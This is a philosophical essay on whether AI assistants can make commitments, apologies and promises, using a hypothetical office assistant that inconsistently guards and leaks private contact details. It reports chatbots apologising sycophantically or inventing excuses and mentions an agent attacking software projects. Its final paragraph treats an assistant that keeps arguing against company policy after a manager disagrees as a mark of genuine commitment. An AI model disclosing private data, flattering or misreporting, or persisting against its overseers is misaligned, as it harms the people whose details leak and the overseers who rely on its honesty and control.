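Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that a perfect record of following a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for being committed to it. Someone can admit that she does too little about climate change and still be committed to doing more. Fleig-Goldstein follows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be ready to criticise herself or accept criticism when she falls short, and then try to do better. A tendency to acquire a habit isn't a commitment either, since people can be prone to social media addiction without thinking that they ought to be addicted.

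Fleig-Goldstein wants a test that doesn't require finding beliefs inside a model, which he expects to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. He proposes that a system is committed to an aim if it changes its methods when its limitations change, so that it keeps pursuing the aim as well as those limitations allow. A man who cares about keeping appointments, for example, will start writing them down when his memory gets worse. The Korsakoff patients whom Strijbos and de Bruin discuss don't do this.

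Many AI agents keep notes, but usually because their instructions tell them to. An agent without such instructions would be more impressive if it noticed that it was losing track of what it had said and found a way around the problem. Even that may not amount to a commitment. A chess program that searches fewer moves when its clock runs low also adapts to its limits, but it can't respond to criticism of how it played. Fleig-Goldstein allows commitments to vary in strength, so he might count such adaptation as a very weak commitment.

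### Two requests for private details

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on a language model. Maria asks for a colleague's home address to send him flowers. The assistant declines and writes, "He may not want people at work to know where he lives." The model would have refused any request for a home address, even if the colleague had pinned his to the office noticeboard. The next day Paul asks for another colleague's private phone number to invite her to a party. The same reason applies, since she may not want people at work to have her number, but the assistant gives it to him.

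Perhaps nobody notices. But if Maria hears about it and asks for an explanation, the assistant could respond in several ways:

- It could merely agree with her, by apologising, promising to be more careful, and giving out another private number an hour later.
- It could change its conduct, by asking people before it passes on their details.
- It could change its words, by admitting that it refuses every request for a home address, whatever the person wants.
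- It could defend itself, by pointing out that the second colleague lists her private number in the staff directory.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. They describe a user who asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon and then asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man. Gemini apologised for "a subconscious bias on my part". The company could test its assistant by having Maria complain about a number it never gave out. If the assistant apologises anyway, its apology for the real mistake means little.

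Another of their examples looks more like repair. A chatbot told a user that it couldn't link to its sources, partly because of copyright. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot replied that its training data contained no links and that it should not have mentioned copyright. The reply could be an honest correction or a second invention, and we can't tell which from the conversation alone.

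### Correction that lasts

McGeer asks for skill in shared norms, responsiveness to correction, and a community that holds the speaker to her word. The assistant may well have the skill. If it can explain why people value privacy and see that a phone number raises the same issue as an address, it understands the norm quite well. Giving Paul the number doesn't disqualify it, since McGeer allows for ordinary lapses, and its response to Maria matters more than the lapse itself.

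An assistant could make a repair by changing either its conduct or its words, provided that the change lasted. But if a user's complaint disappears when she closes the window, the assistant could accept the same correction in every conversation and never improve. It might do well within a single conversation but, like a Korsakoff patient, not remember the correction in the next. A note that it reads in every later conversation would help. Further training would also help, although the developer would then decide which corrections to keep.

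McGeer also expects people to correct one another, so the assistant should sometimes tell Maria that she is wrong. By this standard, an assistant that politely refers her to the staff directory does better than one that always gives in.

### Being easy to work with

For Zawidzki, a self-description is useful if other people can plan around it. The staff might learn from the assistant's answer to Maria that they should ask colleagues directly for private details, and that they can trust the assistant with their own. The reason it gave can help them plan even though it wasn't why the assistant originally refused. The assistant doesn't have to remember giving the reason, if its weights reliably lead it to protect private details. Merely agreeing with critics is useless, because nobody can plan around a promise that the assistant makes to everyone who complains and then breaks.

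On Zawidzki's account, a believer has to be easy to work with and also has to defend her claims when someone challenges them. The second requirement excludes a vending machine with an accurate label, which is easy to work with but can't defend a claim. The assistant can at least offer Maria a defence and then act on it.

The greater difficulty is that people coordinate by relying on their similarity to each other. Maria assumes that anyone who is careful about addresses will be careful about phone numbers. A model that has learned to talk like a discreet person may be indiscreet in cases where no discreet person would be, so its self-description could mislead her more than a human colleague's would.

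### Frankish on the chat game

In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) applies his theory to chatbots such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He starts with a generous standard, crediting a system with a belief if doing so helps to predict what it does, whatever is going on inside it. When he asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also replied that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan who wanted to visit the town where he married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could predict such answers only by attributing the belief to the model, so he concludes that the model has it.

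Frankish is much less willing to attribute desires than beliefs to chatbots. People inform and persuade one another because they are social creatures with needs, and he argues that a chatbot has none. He grants it only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which involves responding to text in ways that people would find cooperative. In his view, it makes moves in this game but never asserts, warns or apologises. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

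If Frankish is right, the assistant can't commit itself as Priya did when she adopted the view that patience matters. It can reason from the premise that privacy matters, and it may know what a policy of protecting private details requires. But it has no desire to keep the policy, so it will drop the policy whenever another response would be a better move in the game. Frankish concludes that developers cannot get such models to regulate themselves, because the models have "no skin in the game".

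Frankish's own comparison with chess computers suggests a reply. He grants that a chess computer wants to play chess, although it has no needs either, because attributing this desire helps to predict its moves. If the assistant protected private details in every conversation, resisted pressure and asked permission when in doubt, attributing to it a desire to protect them would be just as helpful. Frankish could say that these are all moves in the chat game, but that was more plausible when chatbots only produced text. He attributes more desires to people because their words are part of a large web of other behaviour. Current AI agents also send messages, edit files and, in the case of Mythos 5, attack software projects. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) had already argued that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires involve.

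Wanting to protect privacy is still different from wanting to keep one's word. A researcher could look for the desire to keep one's word by having the assistant adopt arbitrary policies that its training had not favoured, such as answering Paul's questions in alphabetical order, and seeing whether it kept to them when they became inconvenient.

### Whether commitment requires consciousness

Frankish defines superbeliefs as conscious, but his essay on chatbots treats consciousness as a separate question and bases its conclusion on chatbots' lack of needs and desires. McGeer does not mention conscious experience in any of her requirements. But she thinks resentment, guilt and remorse do much to keep people to shared norms, so an assistant that felt nothing would lack one of the usual means of self-regulation, even if it adjusted its conduct in the same way. Zawidzki's suggestion about feelings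 such as shame concerns how self-regulation began in humans, and machines might not have to develop it the same way.

B. Scot Rousse distinguishes experiential awareness from reflective self-consciousness, a unified standpoint from which someone can take a stand and revise it in light of reasons. In his analysis, reflective self-consciousness includes forming commitments, keeping them over time, detecting conflicts and revising. An assistant could apparently do all this without feeling anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly urges more caution about attributing phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, to language models than about attributing beliefs and desires.

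### Dorsch's robot

According to Dorsch, a social robot whose mind people had shaped might learn to represent psychological states, adjust its behaviour as society's norms changed, and eventually apply its mindreading to itself. Drawing on work about cultural evolution and how natural systems come to represent things, he suggests that the robot could regulate itself by norms to a degree usually reserved for humans, and would then meet criteria for moral and legal personhood. At the company's reception desk, such a robot might notice without Maria's help that it had refused to give out an address but had given out a phone number.

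Dorsch nevertheless warns against trying to create a self-knowing agent. People would have to look after its welfare, and this would divert care and resources from humans, other animals and the environment, which badly need help and which people already have a duty to protect. He adds that trying to cultivate moral responsibility in machines could destabilise moral practices.

Frankish recommends a rather similar robot. He isn't sure that anyone should build artificial general intelligence, but thinks that those who want to should begin with social robots that have their own needs and goals. People could then manage these robots by appealing to their interests. Dorsch's warning applies most clearly to this design, because people could also harm those interests. The warning is weaker for an assistant that can regulate itself but has no interests. Babies and many animals need care but can't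 regulate themselves by norms, and the reverse might be true of some machines.

### Asserting, apologising and promising

Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can even assert things. Williams and Bayne, in *Chatting with Bots* (2024), think the claim that they can deserves serious consideration, but also find the objections weighty. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models can't perform speech acts because doing so requires understanding other minds, which requires understanding causes, and the models can't understand causes. That last premise is hard to accept of models that find and fix faults in software.

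Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues compare this to finding a star by looking for Orion's belt, which works whether or not anyone believes in Orion. Pretending that a chatbot has told me something can help me learn a fact in the same way. They argue that pretending doesn't work for apologies, because an apology matters for what the speaker does in making it, including committing herself to do better. They accept that future chatbots might credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, but deny that improvement after an apology would show a change of heart. McGeer would probably care more about the improvement than about whether there had been a change of heart.

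Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose the assistant tells Maria that it will never give out her number. As Scanlon (1998) explains in *Promising*, many philosophers think that people must keep promises because of the rules of a social practice, while others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. On the expectation view, Maria has grounds for complaint as soon as the assistant gives Paul her number, though it may be unclear whom she should blame. On the practice view, the assistant has to be able to take part in the practice, which requires more than producing the right words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists theories on which promising is a special power or involves a joint commitment. The assistant could hardly make a joint commitment with Maria unless it could already commit itself.

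### Playing a part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) recommends thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. People can then use words such as "thinks" without implying that the model has human characteristics it lacks. On this view, the assistant would be playing a discreet colleague, and a character's promises don't bind the actor. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) adds that telling a model to play a villain can instantly reverse its apparent beliefs.

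But an actor is someone else offstage, and it isn't clear that a model has an offstage life. Velleman's robot also makes up its character, yet its story is true because it acts the story out. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), also by Shanahan, suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between role play and authenticity.

A harder point to answer, from the same work, is that a model keeps many possible characters open instead of playing one well-defined character from the start of a conversation. The assistant's answer to Maria could have come from a character who cares about privacy or from one with a rigid rule about addresses, and only Paul's request distinguished them. For the answer to be a commitment, it would have to rule out some of these characters in later conversations, and users would have to be unable to bring them back with a simple instruction.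 Similarly, a woman's promise to her sister would not be worth much if it lapsed whenever a stranger asked her to pretend she had never made it.

### Nothing to lose

Even a stable character may have nothing to lose by breaking its word. Anna risks her colleague's trust when she misses meetings, but as far as anyone knows, the assistant loses nothing if Maria stops using it.

However, people sometimes keep promises when they have nothing to lose. A woman might go on tending a grave because she promised a dying friend she would, even though nobody would find out if she stopped. She needs to care about the promise but doesn't need to fear a penalty, so for Frankish this objection reduces to whether the model has the right desire.

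Penalties also give other people a reason to rely on a speaker. Tests of how often the assistant keeps its word could give Maria a similar reason, and the developer could retrain it if it did badly. But retraining might change what the assistant does without it ever understanding her complaint, and McGeer would want it to respond to the complaint itself.

### Who is bound

Maria and Paul used the same model, but they may have spoken to different speakers. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that users who sense a single companion throughout a conversation are under an illusion. A data centre in Vancouver might process one step of the conversation, and one in Virginia might process the next. Birch compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment, even if each doctor has detailed notes from the previous ones.

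Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. Congdon explains that a thread is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far. Chalmers credits threads with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", but he admits that having these requires little, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. The forum post repeats his comparison of a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real although many computers maintain it.

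On this view, a thread lasts long enough to keep a commitment within one conversation. But Maria and Paul were dealing with different threads, and the one that gave Paul the number had never given anyone a reason. If Maria opens a new conversation to complain, she will be complaining to a third thread, which gave neither the reason nor the number.

Birch's comparison with doctors suggests a better answer than the one he draws from it. If a doctor promises to ring a patient with her test results and then goes on holiday, the patient can expect someone else at the surgery to ring. The promise binds the whole surgery because the staff write such promises down and keep them for one another. The assistant's promises could work the same way if it could see in each conversation the promises it had made in others, and gave them weight.

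This also helps with Congdon's doubts about threads. He expects that a system could switch between two models at every word and still write coherent text, and concludes that threads have little unity. That is a problem for a theory of what a thread is, but a thread may still be bound by what it writes, just as a committee can be bound by a letter its members took turns writing. Replacing the model is riskier. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) suggests that a character might survive a change between two models with sufficiently similar dispositions. If the new model gave less weight to phone numbers, Maria could not count on the character surviving.

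### The developer as author

The developer trained the assistant and the company wrote its instructions, so perhaps its commitments are really theirs. Cousens, in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, discusses promises, orders and job offers in emails when nobody can be sure a person wrote them. If a manager has the assistant draft such an email and sends it in her own name, it seems reasonable to hold her to it, just as if a secretary had drafted it.

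Maria's conversation is different, because nobody at the company or the developer decided to tell her what her colleague might want, and perhaps nobody there will ever read it. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot. We would then have to either broaden our idea of responsibility or deny that the chatbot is speaking at all.

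The fact that someone else gave the assistant its values doesn't settle whether it can make a commitment. Children learn their values from other people too, and on McGeer's and Zawidzki's accounts nobody could become a recognisable agent without such shaping. But a grown child can reject what her parents taught her, or defend it for reasons of her own. The assistant would be doing something similar if it argued that the company's policy made no sense for an address on the noticeboard, and kept arguing this after a manager disagreed without giving a reason. If it instead defends whatever policy the company gave it that morning, Maria should get the promise about her phone number from the company rather than the assistant.
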